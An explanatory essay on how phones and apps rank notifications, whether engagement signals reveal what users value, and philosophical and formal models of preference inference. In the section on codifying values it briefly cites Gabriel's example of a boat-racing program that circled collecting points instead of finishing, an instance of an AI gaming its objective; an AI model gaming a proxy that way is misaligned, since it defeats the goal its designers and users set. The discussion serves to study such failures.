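# Can a notification-prioritisation system codify what its user values?

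## How notifications are ranked, and what it means to ask whose values the ranking serves

A notification is a short alert that an app puts on a phone's screen, often with a sound or a vibration, to tell the user, for example, that a message has arrived, a parcel is on its way or a payment looks suspicious. The phone keeps these alerts in a list that the user can open, read and clear. Pielot, Vradi and Park (2018), in *Dismissed! A Detailed Exploration of How Mobile Phone Users Handle Push Notifications*, logged 794,525 notifications on the Android phones of 278 people in Spain between April and July 2016, and found a median of 56 per person per day. WhatsApp accounted for 39% of the total. The figures are ten years old and come from one country, so they give only a sense of scale.

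The simplest way to order a list of notifications is by time, newest on top. Many apps and phones now use notification prioritisation, which means using a rule or a statistical model to determine whether a notification is sent, whether it makes a sound, and where it appears in the list. The operator of such a system is the company that runs it, which may be the maker of an app (Meta, for Facebook) or of the phone's own software (Apple, for the iPhone).

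Operators tend to describe ranking as showing people what matters to them. Brooks (2025), in *Stay organized and express yourself with Android 16’s new updates*, presented a new Google feature as a way to stay "focused on what matters with fewer distractions", and Samsung promises Galaxy S26 owners that they will "never miss what matters most". Whether a system can do this depends on what it measures and what its makers built it to achieve.

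### Sending and showing

Prioritisation happens in two stages, usually run by different companies. The app's operator decides whether to send a notification, and the phone's software then determines how it appears.

Apps process notifications in much the same steps from one company to the next. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, updated in March 2025, describes Facebook's. An event, such as a friend's comment, new activity in a group or a video found by the recommendation system, creates a candidate notification. The software drops the candidates that the user's settings rule out and runs the platform's integrity checks on the rest. Some notifications, such as those about comments on the user's own posts, then go straight into the app's notification tab. The software scores the others, partly on how well they match what the user tends to interact with. It uses the score and several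 predictions of what the user will do to decide whether to show the notification inside Facebook, then repeats the process to decide whether to push it to the phone as well. Finally, when the user opens the tab, the software sorts the new and recent items by score.

The software sends notifications that score above a threshold and holds back the rest. Operators often also cap how many notifications one person can get in a day or a week. *Push Notifications*, Yan's overview of systems that companies have published, also describes exemptions. LinkedIn, for instance, always sends messages and connection requests, and its model filters only less important news from a user's network. So even a system that learns from behaviour usually has some hand-written rules.

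The phone's side is easiest to follow on Android, because Google publishes the source code. According to AOSP Books' *Notification System*, an unofficial guide to that code, the phone first checks whether the user has blocked the app or that category of its notifications. Each category has an importance level from 0 to 5. Level 0 blocks the notification, levels 1 and 2 show it silently, level 3 adds a sound, level 4 also makes it pop up over the current screen, and level 5 lets an urgent alert fill the screen. The app proposes the level when it first creates the category, and after that only the user can change it. The software then gathers a few facts about the notification, such as whether the sender is in the user's contacts, and sorts the list mostly by recency, with grouped items kept together and recent interruptions on top.

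Android also has a "notification assistant", a component that can use machine learning. Android can hold a notification for 200 milliseconds before it appears while the assistant examines it. The assistant may change the notification's importance level, attach a ranking score, or classify it as news or a promotion. Google's developer reference page *NotificationListenerService.Ranking* also describes a field for a guess at the user's feelings, with values for a likely positive and a likely negative reaction.

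By 2026 several phone makers were using models at this stage. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 describes priority notifications that the phone selects and places at the top of the stack. Samsung has a similar feature, and Google's feature silences and groups promotions and news. Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026) reported in November, in *Pixel’s upcoming Priority notifications could cut the line and get colorful highlights*, that Google was also testing a top slot for urgent items, though they were working from unfinished code and Google had not released the feature.

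An app's operator compares that app's notifications only with each other. Only the phone's software can weigh a message from a relative against an alert from a bank. But if the app wrongly holds back a notification, the phone's software can't correct the mistake.

### Ana's four notifications

An invented example makes the remaining terms easier to define. In it, a user named Ana receives four notifications at about the same time. The numbers are also invented, and chosen so that what she clicks differs from what she cares about.

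| Notification | Chance that Ana clicks it | App rank | Place in Ana's own order, on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message from her sister | 60% | 1 | 3 |
| Suggested video | 40% | 2 | 4 |
| Bank fraud alert | 30% | 7 | 1 |
| Medicine reminder | 5% | 9 | 2 |

The first column of figures concerns engagement, which means what a user observably does with an item: clicking it, dismissing it, replying, or opening the app. A 60% click chance means that Ana would click about sixty out of a hundred such messages. Engineers can check these predictions. At LinkedIn, in Yan's account, they divided the number of notifications that users acted on by the number the model had predicted, and aimed for a ratio of 1. A model can score exactly 1 and still contain no information about which notifications were worth having, because the test only counts clicks.

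Ana's medicine reminder shows how wide the gap can get. She reads it on the locked screen, takes the tablet and swipes the reminder away. The reminder has done its job, but the log shows a dismissal. Pielot and colleagues make the same point with a text message such as "see you at 6pm", which needs no reply and no visit to the app. They also distinguish between seeing, checking, consuming and removing a notification. A system that records only clicks counts most of these as failures.

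When an operator uses engagement to stand in for what Ana wants, engagement is a behavioural proxy, a measured behaviour used in place of something nobody can measure directly. Her click on the fraud alert would be a proxy for her wanting fraud alerts. Proxies can be reasonable. For instance, Ana wants to hear from her sister, and she clicks on her sister's messages.

A model that predicts clicks needs two kinds of data, which are often confused. An input signal is information the model uses to make a prediction, such as how many video suggestions Ana clicked last month or how long ago she last opened the video app. A training label is the outcome the model learns to predict, such as whether she clicked this particular suggestion. Meta lists similar input signals, such as past clicks on notifications of the same type and time since the user was last active, and uses the same signals to predict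 different outcomes, including the chance that the user will click and the chance that they will turn off push notifications.

The distinction matters for judging newer systems. Suppose Ana's phone starts to read the text of every notification, so that it can tell a fraud alert from a credit card offer. The text gives the system much more information, but if the training label is still a click, that information only helps it predict what she will click.

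The system also has an objective, which is the quantity engineers build it to maximise. Suppose the phone has room for two notifications at the top of the screen and the objective is expected clicks. The sister's message and the video together give 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 expected clicks, while the fraud alert and the medicine reminder give 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35. Software with that objective will always choose the first pair, and by that measure the choice is correct. Operators also use other objectives. Yan describes models at Pinterest and Twitter that take account of whether people will unsubscribe or switch notifications off, which would count against the video if it annoyed Ana enough. But unsubscribing is still behaviour, so it reflects only irritation strong enough to make her act.

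### Ranking by app

The table's second column of figures shows app rank, which needs no model. App rank orders the user's apps by use or by clicks and gives each notification its app's place in that order. Ana opens her messaging app most often, followed by her video app. She rarely opens the bank's app and almost never opens the medicine app. Her fraud alert therefore ranks seventh regardless of its content, as would the bank's advertisement for a new credit card.

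The nearest documented case of such a system is the iPhone's scheduled summary, which collects less urgent notifications and delivers them at set times. Apple wrote in *iOS 15 is available today* (2021) that the most relevant items rise to the top "based on how a user interacts with apps". Its support page *Use notifications on your iPhone or iPad* still described the order as depending on "how you use your apps" in a version that covers features of iOS 17, two releases later. An app can also attach a relevance score to each notification, which helps to determine which one the summary features, according to Apple's reference for developers. OneSignal, a company that sells notification services to app makers, adds that the score doesn't affect how an app's notifications rank against those of other apps. If the score settles only the order within an app, something else must settle the order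 between apps, and Apple's wording suggests that it is how the user uses them.

That isn't proof, because Apple's phrase would also cover a model in which app use is one signal among many, and neither company gives a formula. Other parts of the documents are evidence against app rank. Android's standard sort, as AOSP Books describes it, has no term for how much the user uses an app, and Republic World (2025) reported that Google's organizer looks at the content of each notification, not just the app that sent it. App rank is best treated as a simple proxy that a system could use, and one prominent feature probably comes close to using it.

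Ana's phone could use either proxy, click chance or app rank, and it would put her sister first, then the video, the fraud alert and the medicine reminder. On reflection, she would put the fraud alert first, then the medicine reminder, her sister and the video. Both proxies rank the video above the fraud alert and the medicine reminder, and they get four of the six pairs the wrong way round. A random order would get three wrong on average. A click-chance threshold can't fix this. If the phone makes a sound only for a click chance of 35% or more, Ana hears about the video but not the fraud alert. If the threshold is 20%, she hears about both, but the medicine reminder stays silent.

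The ranking learned from Ana's behaviour would have put the fraud alert third, but on many phones the alert would probably still reach her at once. The bank could mark it as time-sensitive, and Apple designed its summary so that time-sensitive notifications, messages and calls skip it and arrive immediately. This exception depends on a rule that somebody wrote and on the bank's judgement of its own message, rather than on anything the system learned from Ana.

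### What Ana says, what she would think, and what she cares about

The last column of the table differs in kind from the other two, and it rests on three notions that people don't distinguish in everyday talk about "preferences".

A stated preference is what a user says they want, either when someone asks or when they choose a setting. Ana states one if she turns off suggestions in the video app or switches on time-sensitive notifications for her bank. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, a user can allow or forbid notifications for each app, choose immediate delivery or the summary, and turn prioritising on or off. A setting the user didn't choose is not a stated preference. Google's *Use AI to manage your notifications* explains that the organizer on Pixel phones is on by default for promotions and news. If Ana has never opened that menu, Google chose the setting, and we can't infer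 her preference from it.

A reflective preference is what a user would want after informed and unhurried thought. If asked in passing, Ana might say that video suggestions are fine. If she had seen how many evenings they took up and had taken the time to think it over, she might put them last, as she does in the table. The example stipulates her reflective order. An operator can't do that for a real user, because logs don't record a person's considered view and the person may never have formed one.

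A value is more fundamental than either, because it is a lasting standard by which someone judges their own wants and choices. Ana, for example, values being reachable for her family. Suppose her sister next writes that their father is in hospital. The message comes from the same app and sender as before, with the same predicted chance of a click, but Ana would now want it above everything else on the screen. Her old order of four notifications would put it in the wrong place, but a ranking based on the value behind that order would put it first. Codifying that value means building it into the system's rules or objective so that the decisions follow from it. Producing a list that happens to match what she wants is not enough.

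Asking whose values a ranking serves means asking which standard explains its decisions. That standard might be Ana's, or it might just as well be the video company's interest in having her open its app, and the two will sometimes produce the same list.

The answer depends partly on whether, and under what conditions, behaviour shows what users want. Ana's clicks were accurate about her sister but misleading about her medicine, and nothing in the click record distinguishes the two cases. Better evidence would still leave open whether an operator may act on what it infers. It might correctly work out that Ana cares most about her health, though she never told it so. If it may act on that inference, it could rearrange her screen for her own good without her knowledge, or it could let her see the inference, dispute it and set the aim herself. Both approaches might produce the same list on a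 given morning, so the list alone cannot settle when a system treats its user as an agent, someone with goals of their own.

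## What it would take to codify a value

Suppose the maker of Ana's phone says that its notification ranking reflects how much she cares about her health. This could mean that Ana wrote a rule for this, that the company's engineers included health in the ranking's objective, or only that notifications a health-conscious person would want tend to rank near the top. People might call any of these codifying a value, but they require very different things of the system. Ana's medicine reminder is a good test case for all three because it works even if she doesn't click on it.

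### Three senses, tried on one reminder

Ana could write a rule that notifications from the medicine app always make a sound and stay on top. The reminder would then arrive every morning at eight, whatever the click model predicts. This rule follows from her value, but only because she did the reasoning. She wants to stay well, the tablets keep her well, and she forgets them without a prompt. The phone stores only her conclusion, so if her doctor ends the treatment, it will keep sounding until she changes the rule, and if the app starts to advertise vitamins, the advertisements will sound too. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) warns that any system that simply follows instructions can take them too literally, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and got what he asked for. Ana's problem is mild, and she can fix it in a minute.

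The engineers could instead add health to the objective. They would need a quantity to stand for it, and the easiest to measure is probably the number of doses that users confirm in the app. Gabriel points out that a broad aim is hard to specify, so a system will usually optimise a proxy, and that optimising even an almost correct proxy can have disastrous results. In his example, a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Similarly, software on Ana's phone might repeat the reminder every two minutes until she taps "taken". She would soon learn to tap it before taking her dose.

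A second difficulty is that the engineers chose health as the objective and decided how much it should count, so even with better measurement the system would codify the company's idea of Ana's health. Ana cares about her health, but she also doesn't want her colleagues to see the name of her medicine on a screen in a meeting, and the objective has no term for that.

The remaining possibility is a ranking that merely correlates with what Ana values. The click ranking in the original example doesn't even do that, because her 5% chance of clicking puts the reminder last. But suppose the app's makers redesign the reminder to keep sounding until she taps a button, and she now taps it nine times out of ten. The predicted click chance rises to 90%, and the same software puts the reminder first. The reminder's new design caused this change, while Ana's concern for her health and the ranking software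 stayed the same. If the video app used the same design, its suggestions would also rise in the ranking.

Ana still gets her reminder, and on an ordinary morning that may be all she needs. But an operator that claims to show her what matters to her is claiming more than that the system's choices happen to match what she values.

### Four conditions

Whether a system's decisions follow from a value or merely agree with it depends on what the system would decide in different circumstances. To find the conditions for codifying a value, we can therefore change Ana's circumstances and ask how the system should rank her notifications.

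A system that codifies Ana's value has to respond to the value and not only to a habit that accompanies it. If she starts reading the reminder on her watch, the phone stops recording any reaction, but the reminder matters as much as before and should keep its priority. If her doctor tells her that the tablets are now optional and she still glances at the reminder from routine, its priority should drop. A defender of behavioural data could reply that habits often come from values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) allow in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people may store the results of earlier evaluation and act on them automatically, and that an observer can still make sense of the habit in light of the value. Habit is therefore good evidence, but the system should not treat it as decisive when other evidence indicates that habit and value do not match.

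The system also has to apply the value to new cases. Suppose a pharmacy app Ana installed yesterday sends a recall notice for her tablets. She has never clicked on the app's notifications, and her own rule names a different app, but anyone who understood why she wants the reminder would put the recall notice at the top. Gabriel observes that behaviour gives reliable information only about choices people face, so rare situations such as emergencies are hard to model even though they may matter a great deal. If a value is a lasting standard, a list of past verdicts is not enough to codify it, because the list doesn't cover new cases.

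The system also has to settle conflicts between values as Ana would. Suppose the reminder comes due while she is on the phone to the hospital about her father. Health counts in favour of a sound and family counts against it. This case fits the three-step model of human choice from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in which a person evaluates the options under several separate concepts, brings those evaluations into a common order as far as she can (they call this commensuration), and then decides. Commensuration depends on context. If an operator learned every one of Ana's values but supplied its own weights, the resulting list would follow the operator's priorities.

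Finally, Ana has to be able to recognise the result and correct it, which she couldn't do with a page of numerical weights. If the phone displayed "health reminders come first because you rarely miss one", she could answer that these tablets are for hay fever and can wait.

The last condition, that Ana can recognise and correct the result, is open to challenge. If a perfectly accurate servant made every decision from Ana's values but never explained any of them, it would be odd to deny that the servant acted on her values. The condition is better understood as the way anyone could find out that a real system has codified a value, and the way to keep the system accurate as she changes. Since no real system is perfectly accurate, that is reason enough to require it.

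| | Habit and value come apart | Recall notice from a new app | Reminder during the hospital call | Can Ana see and correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's own rule | Unaffected by habit, but she must update it when her value changes | Missed until she writes another rule | Right only if she foresaw the case | Yes |
| Health in the objective | Follows confirmed doses | Caught if the engineers counted recalls | Settled by the engineers' weights | Only if the operator lets her |
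| Click ranking | Follows the habit | No clicks on it to learn from | Settled by click chance | Only by clicking differently |

### Whether choices are all there is

Each of these conditions assumes there is something behind Ana's behaviour for the ranking to get right. A long tradition in economics does not make that assumption. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers based on observable choices, an approach now known as revealed preference. Older theories began with preferences and derived choices from them. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference begins with choice and treats the preference order as a formal description of it, so consistency is a property of the choices themselves. In this sense, Ana prefers the video if she opens it when she could have opened the reminder. Anyone can check that claim against the record without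 second-guessing her.

*The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) is the best-known recent defence of the approach. Gul and Pesendorfer argue that economics is about choices, so a discovery about the brain can't refute an economic model that makes no claims about brains. They were arguing against enthusiasm for neuroeconomics and behavioural economics, but they accepted that psychological research can be useful, as Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) notes. Schipper replies that standard economics already has content that no general choice procedure could reveal.

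Their position is strong for prediction, because an engineer can forecast Ana's clicks without a theory of her mind. But getting from that forecast to "what matters to you" takes a further assumption. Dalton and Ghosal write that standard normative economics makes this assumption, treating the preferences revealed by someone's choices as identical to those that represent that person's best interests.

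Amartya Sen attacked the theory in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and again in *Rational Fools* (1977). The later essay is mainly about what he called commitment, which is choosing something you expect to leave you worse off than an alternative would, for instance out of duty. If Ana chairs a parents' committee and opens every one of its tedious messages because she promised to, an operator can't learn anything about her welfare from her clicks, but can learn something about her values, since she values keeping her word. Sen's argument is therefore more of a problem for someone who uses clicks to infer what is good for Ana than for someone who uses them to infer what she values.

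Daniel Hausman's objection is more fundamental because it applies to both inferences. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), which Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden discuss at length in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), he defines a preference as a ranking that takes in everything the person thinks relevant to how much she values the options. Such a ranking can rest on a false belief. Ana might swipe away a real fraud alert because she thinks it is a scam, and it would be wrong to conclude that she prefers to let the fraud go ahead. A choice depends on both what someone wants and what she believes, so an observer can infer what she wants only by knowing what she believes.

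Hausman concludes that preferences are evidence about well-being, but that well-being does not consist in satisfying them. Preferences are good evidence when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted. The distortions he lists include inertia, inattention, short-sightedness and addiction, all of which are common in phone use.

Revealed preference theory has developed since Sen's essays. In *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, Hédoin (2016) argues that the modern version partly avoids Sen's criticism but, outside consumer choice and markets, still has trouble with incomplete preferences and with the several levels on which one person can be an agent.

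### Wanting to have a want

Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) is the classic account of those levels, and a teaching page from Pomona College sets out its definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a desire. Frankfurt calls it a second-order volition when someone wants a particular desire to move her to act. A doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

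Frankfurt thought second-order volitions were essential to being a person. A creature without them, which he called a wanton, may reason well about how to get what it wants but doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act. An unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to prevail, so when he takes the drug, he can meaningfully say that the force that moved him was not his own.

Suppose Ana opens the suggested video at eleven at night and wishes she were less drawn to such videos. Another user opens it and is glad to be someone who enjoys it, and a third has never thought about the matter. The log entry is the same for all three. A ranking trained on clicks thus treats every user as a wanton, because clicks show which desire a user acted on but not which one the user wanted to act on. Frankfurt's account also explains how a value can be a standard for judging one's own wants without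 being a moral code.

Ana's wishes about her own wishes aren't necessarily her values. Her disapproval of the videos might be left over from a magazine article that criticised them, and the half-hour of comedy might be the best part of her day. The Pomona page raises the questions of whether second-order desires are always what a person really wants and why the series should stop at the second level. According to Scanlon, Frankfurt himself later raised a similar question about higher-order attitudes. He appealed to decisive commitment, wholeheartedness and satisfaction to stop the regress, but Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, finds his notion of identification too strong for this purpose and his notion of satisfaction too weak.

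The example of the addict may also make the theory look better than it is. The Experimental Philosophy Blog suggests that we see a desire for heroin as foreign to someone's true self partly because heroin is bad. It offers a more neutral case, in which a student named Sandra is strongly drawn to one subject but concludes whenever she reflects that she should concentrate on another. It's much less obvious which subject expresses her true self. What people want to want is evidence about what they value, and often better evidence than a click, but it can be wrong too.

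### Six things a system could follow

Gabriel's paper distinguishes six targets that product announcements conflate. He was writing about artificial agents in general, including many far more powerful than a notification list. The third column below applies his targets to Ana's reminder.

| Target | The system does what ... | Ana's reminder | A difficulty Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | I tell it to do | Sounds, and so do the vitamin offers | Excessive literalism |
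| Expressed intentions | I mean it to do | Sounds; the vitamin offers don't | Intentions can be misinformed, and may be missing when needed |
| Revealed preferences | my behaviour reveals I prefer | Sinks, because she swipes it away | People choose things that harm them |
| Informed preferences | I would want if rational and informed | Rises, if knowing the effects of a missed dose would make her want that | Someone must correct the observed preferences, and informed people can still have harmful ends |
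| Interests | is objectively best for me | Rises, whether she likes it or not | Gives no way to weigh the claims of different people |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Depends on the principles | Which principles, and who picks them? |

Informed preferences are close to what "reflective" means. Interests are easy to confuse with values because serving either often requires the same action. A system built to serve Ana's interests would push the reminder even if she had decided, after careful thought, that the side effects weren't worth it. That would promote her health without codifying her value.

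Gabriel favours values, partly because principles can combine a user's direction with objective limits. But he means moral values, which may belong to a whole society, and much of what Ana cares about on her phone isn't moral in any ordinary sense. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that his definition is too vague to put into practice, and defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely instrumental. This definition suits Ana better, because being reachable for her family is such a criterion, whereas keeping the messaging app switched on is only a means to it. An operator can also use the definition to ask which choices she made because of that value.

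These writers largely agree that revealed preferences aren't enough. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus on this, and gives the example of someone who clicks a link without benefiting from it or expressing a value by it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences of any kind are the wrong basic unit, because a preference ranks one option above another without including the reason. They call preference a "thin" concept, in contrast with "thick" ones such as health or humour, which both describe and evaluate. Two people might both put the medicine reminder above the video, one to stay well and the other to avoid a quarrel with her husband. Although their rankings match, they might rank a recall notice for the medicine differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that without the reasons, we are unlikely to predict how preferences extend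 to new options in ways the person would endorse.

This makes the conditions harder to meet than they look. An engineer can't just add a "helpful" column to the data, because whether an alert helps depends on what Ana is trying to do at the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues thought in 2024 that language models might learn to approximate such concepts from human text, as part of a more structured model of how people reason. Even then, they would hold a general-purpose assistant to the standard of a good assistant rather than to its user's preferences, which change over time and between contexts. The people affected would agree on what that standard requires.

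### If there is nothing there to codify

Ana has a reflective order only by stipulation, and a real user might have none. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, psychologists who edited *The Construction of Preference* (2006), showed that many people choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. If the order depends on whether people are asked for a choice or a price, they may be working out their preferences when asked rather than recalling preferences they already had.

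Infante and colleagues describe two further experiments of this kind. In one, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. In the other, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. Whatever the delivery time, they were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier. Both results show an inconsistency, but neither establishes which answer is the mistake. Ana might likewise choose next week's notification settings differently at breakfast and at midnight, or depending on whether she is selecting what to keep or what to remove.

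Many behavioural economists respond by trying to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, and argue that it assumes an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. To test the assumption, they invent SuperReasoner, who has the feelings of an ordinary man called Joe but unlimited intelligence, memory and willpower. In a cafeteria, Joe takes cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasure of cake, but this knowledge may not settle which is better overall. If it doesn't, he can take whichever is more prominent without making an error in reasoning, and Joe has no hidden preference to recover.

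Identifying the inner agent with slow, deliberate thinking does not help either. Infante and colleagues point out that such thinking may have evolved to support faster processes, and may be unable to produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself.

This objection is serious when applied to a phone. If Ana has no settled view on whether an everyday message from her sister should come above the medicine reminder, she may deal with whichever is on top. The operator's ranking would then produce the preference it is meant to reflect.

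Those who still want to speak of reflective preferences have several replies. Some mistakes can be identified without assuming an inner agent. Infante and colleagues accept that a household paying more than it needs to for identical electricity has probably made one, and Ana's swiping away a real fraud alert looks similar. They also acknowledge, in *On the Econ within* (2016), that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a more general defence, which bases purified preferences on structural rationality (roughly, whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than on an inner self's reasoning. This removes the inner agent but doesn't always determine what the person's purified preference is, because someone who values a mug at both $3 and $7 could become consistent at either price.

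The most promising reply is to stop requiring a complete order. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel to respect only those preferences that survive changes in irrelevant circumstances, such as how a cafeteria displays its food, and to accept the ambiguity that remains. Infante and colleagues find the criterion rather unhelpful because it can leave so much unranked. For notifications, though, it is useful to know where the gaps are. Ana may put the fraud alert above the video however and whenever she is asked, but have no stable view on whether her sister or the reminder should come first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that formal models can represent such gaps instead of forcing every pair into an order.

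On this reading, a reflective preference is a judgement that the actual Ana reaches by thinking, and that doesn't change when someone varies things she considers irrelevant. She needn't have held it beforehand. The objection probably applies less strongly to values than to rankings, since someone who gives two prices for a mug doesn't usually hold two opinions about whether her family should be able to reach her. It applies more strongly to the weights between values, because they are much like prices. The condition about conflicts therefore needs a limit. The system should settle conflicts as Ana would where she has a stable view. Elsewhere it should ask her or use a simple rule she can see, such as newest first, without presenting the result as her choice.

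Robert Sugden, one of the three critics, would go further. His later book tries to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, grounded in what people could agree to (Collins, *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*). Thoma (2020) considers Sugden's critique powerful. His approach favours giving Ana good options over guessing at her hidden preferences. But the notifications have to be in some order before she sees them, so the operator can't leave the whole choice to her.

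## When behaviour can reveal what a user wants: the formal models

To rank Ana's notifications, an operator has to rely mostly on a record of what she did with earlier ones. How much that record can reveal depends on how her wants produce her behaviour. Several researchers have modelled this connection mathematically, so we can work out when a click is good evidence of what she wants, when it is worthless and when it is misleading.

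### What one click is worth

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat the value of an item as a hidden variable, which affects what a user does but isn't recorded in any log. In their model, a user either values a particular item or doesn't. This is a narrower sense of "value" than a lasting standard such as being reachable for family. Clicks, replies and other engagement are evidence of whether the user values the item. The system's objective becomes P(value | behaviours), the probability that the user values an item given everything they did with it.

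Suppose Ana values 30% of her notifications, and clicks 40% of those she values and 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 notifications, she clicks 120 of the 300 she values and 140 of the 700 she doesn't. A click therefore raises the probability that she values a notification from 30% to 46% (120 of 260), so she still probably doesn't value a given notification she clicked. If she doesn't click, the probability falls to 24%.

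The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two click rates, which here is two to one. Suppose instead that Ana clicks a medicine reminder 5% of the time whether she values it or not. The ratio is then one to one, so neither a click nor its absence changes the probability that she values it. More data doesn't help, because a thousand more mornings would only give a more precise estimate of the 5%.

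An operator that gives clicks the same weight for every type of notification ignores these differences. The table below adds invented figures to Ana's four notifications, chosen to produce her original click chances. The last column shows the score from software that learned the 46% and 24% above and applies them to every notification. Her sister's message scores 60% of 46 plus 40% of 24, or about 37.

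| Notification | Share Ana values | Click chance if she values it | Click chance if she doesn't | Overall click chance | Score with one click weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message from her sister | 75% | 70% | 30% | 60% | 37 |
| Suggested video | 20% | 60% | 35% | 40% | 33 |
| Bank fraud alert | 90% | 32% | 12% | 30% | 31 |
| Medicine reminder | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 25 |

The scores follow the order of Ana's click chances, so the video still ranks above the fraud alert and the reminder. Any single positive weight on clicks would give the same order. With separate rates for each type, a click on a video raises the probability that she values it only from 20% to 30%, while ignoring a fraud alert lowers the alert's probability only from 90% to 87%. She is therefore almost three times as likely to value a fraud alert she ignored as a video she clicked.

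The operator's log contains only the overall click chance. The video's 40% chance would fit just as well if Ana valued 80% of the suggestions and clicked 45% of those and 20% of the rest. A click would then mean a 90% chance that she valued the video.

Even the right rates wouldn't measure how much Ana values something, because value in this model is either present or absent. A warning that protects her savings counts the same as a joke she enjoyed. The shares in the table match her reflective order only because the example's numbers were chosen to match it.

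### One signal with a known meaning

Milli and colleagues get past the ambiguity by making an assumption about a single behaviour, which they call the anchor. Users of Twitter (now X) could press "See less often" on a notification, and the researchers assumed that nobody presses it on an item they value. The anchor also has to meet three conditions:

- It carries information about value, whatever else the user did with the item.
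- No other recorded behaviour depends on it, which is plausible if it is usually the last thing a user does with an item.
- Once a user has pressed it, the press means the same whether or not they opened the item first.

Milli and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the data determine P(value | behaviours) uniquely if the modeller can supply a few other quantities. One is the overall share of items that users value. They set this at 50% and argue that the choice doesn't matter much because it only rescales the results. Another is how often users click items they value and how often they click items they don't, which was the information missing in Ana's case.

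To estimate those rates, they compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. Suppose, for illustration, that people click 2% of the random notifications and 5% of the chosen ones. Then the click rate is 2% for notifications they don't value and must be 8% for those they do, since the average of 2% and 8% is 5%. If a user clicks a chosen notification, there is then an 80% chance that they value it. If the researchers had assumed that users valued 30% of the chosen notifications, the same click rates would have made that chance 72%.

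Milli and colleagues call this step a rough heuristic and point out a danger. If the algorithm had learned to pick notifications that attract clicks, people might click its choices more often for reasons unrelated to value. The model would then treat those extra clicks as evidence that the algorithm is good at finding what people value.

They fitted the model to three days of data on Twitter's machine-learned push notifications, such as news that several people had liked a tweet. They also had to draw a diagram of which behaviours depend on which, since a user has to open a tweet before replying to it, for example. Two versions of the diagram gave very different results from the same data:

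| Behaviour | Probability of value, earlier diagram | Probability of value, final diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification in the app | 32% | 65% |
| Opening it from the home screen | 44% | 69% |
| Watching a video in the tweet | 25% | 77% |
| Replying | 57% | 93% |
| Marking the tweet as a favourite | 67% | 95% |
| Retweeting | 72% | 96% |

The starting probability of value was 50%. A click lowered it in the earlier version and raised it in the final one. The researchers found that people tended to press "See less often" after clicking or opening a notification, probably because they needed to look at the tweet before judging it. The earlier diagram left out this link, so clicks looked like a sign of dislike. In the final version, a long stay in the app was also strong evidence of value if the user had entered through the notification (91%), but weaker evidence if they were already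 in the app (64%).

Adding the link was reasonable, but the researchers noticed the fault because the results looked wrong, so final results that look right are only weak evidence for the model. They recommend stronger tests, such as comparing its output with users' survey answers or studying why people act as they do, since people sometimes mark a tweet as a favourite to bookmark it or to end a conversation. The 2021 paper reports only whether the behaviours relate to each other as expected. It shows that one signal with a known meaning can help to interpret many ambiguous ones, but only evidence from users could show whether the result is what they would call valuable.

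Ana's phone would need an anchor too, and it isn't obvious what that could be. Even switching off a category of notifications may not be a reliable one, because after three false alarms she might switch off fraud alerts while still wanting to hear about real fraud. Rates learned from Twitter's notifications also would not carry over to medicine reminders, because Twitter's were all recommendations of roughly one kind.

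### Notifications that nobody sees

Random sending also helps with the exposure problem, another fault in behavioural data. People can only click what they see, and the ranking affects what they see. Suppose Ana would click 30% of parcel updates and 30% of local news alerts if she saw them all. Her phone lists parcel updates at the top, where she sees 90% of them, and news alerts at the bottom, where she sees 10%. The log shows click rates of 27% and 3%. Software that learns from these rates will estimate that she is nine times as interested in parcels and keep the news at the bottom, so next month's log will show the same gap. If an app's operator never sends a type of notification, the log has no click rate for it.

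The title of *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) names two harms of training recommenders on data they have shaped. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a related problem, in which a platform chooses between popular items of fixed basic worth and niche items of uncertain worth. A platform that shows only the popular items gets no evidence about the niche ones.

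One remedy is to record whether Ana saw each notification. If she saw 10% of her news alerts and clicked 3% of the total, she clicked 30% of those she saw. Milli and colleagues include a separate variable for whether a user viewed a notification in Twitter's notification tab. They treat viewing as a chance event unrelated to value, because people open the tab for many reasons. This assumption is harder to defend on a phone that orders notifications by predicted interest, because the order affects which ones the user is likely to see.

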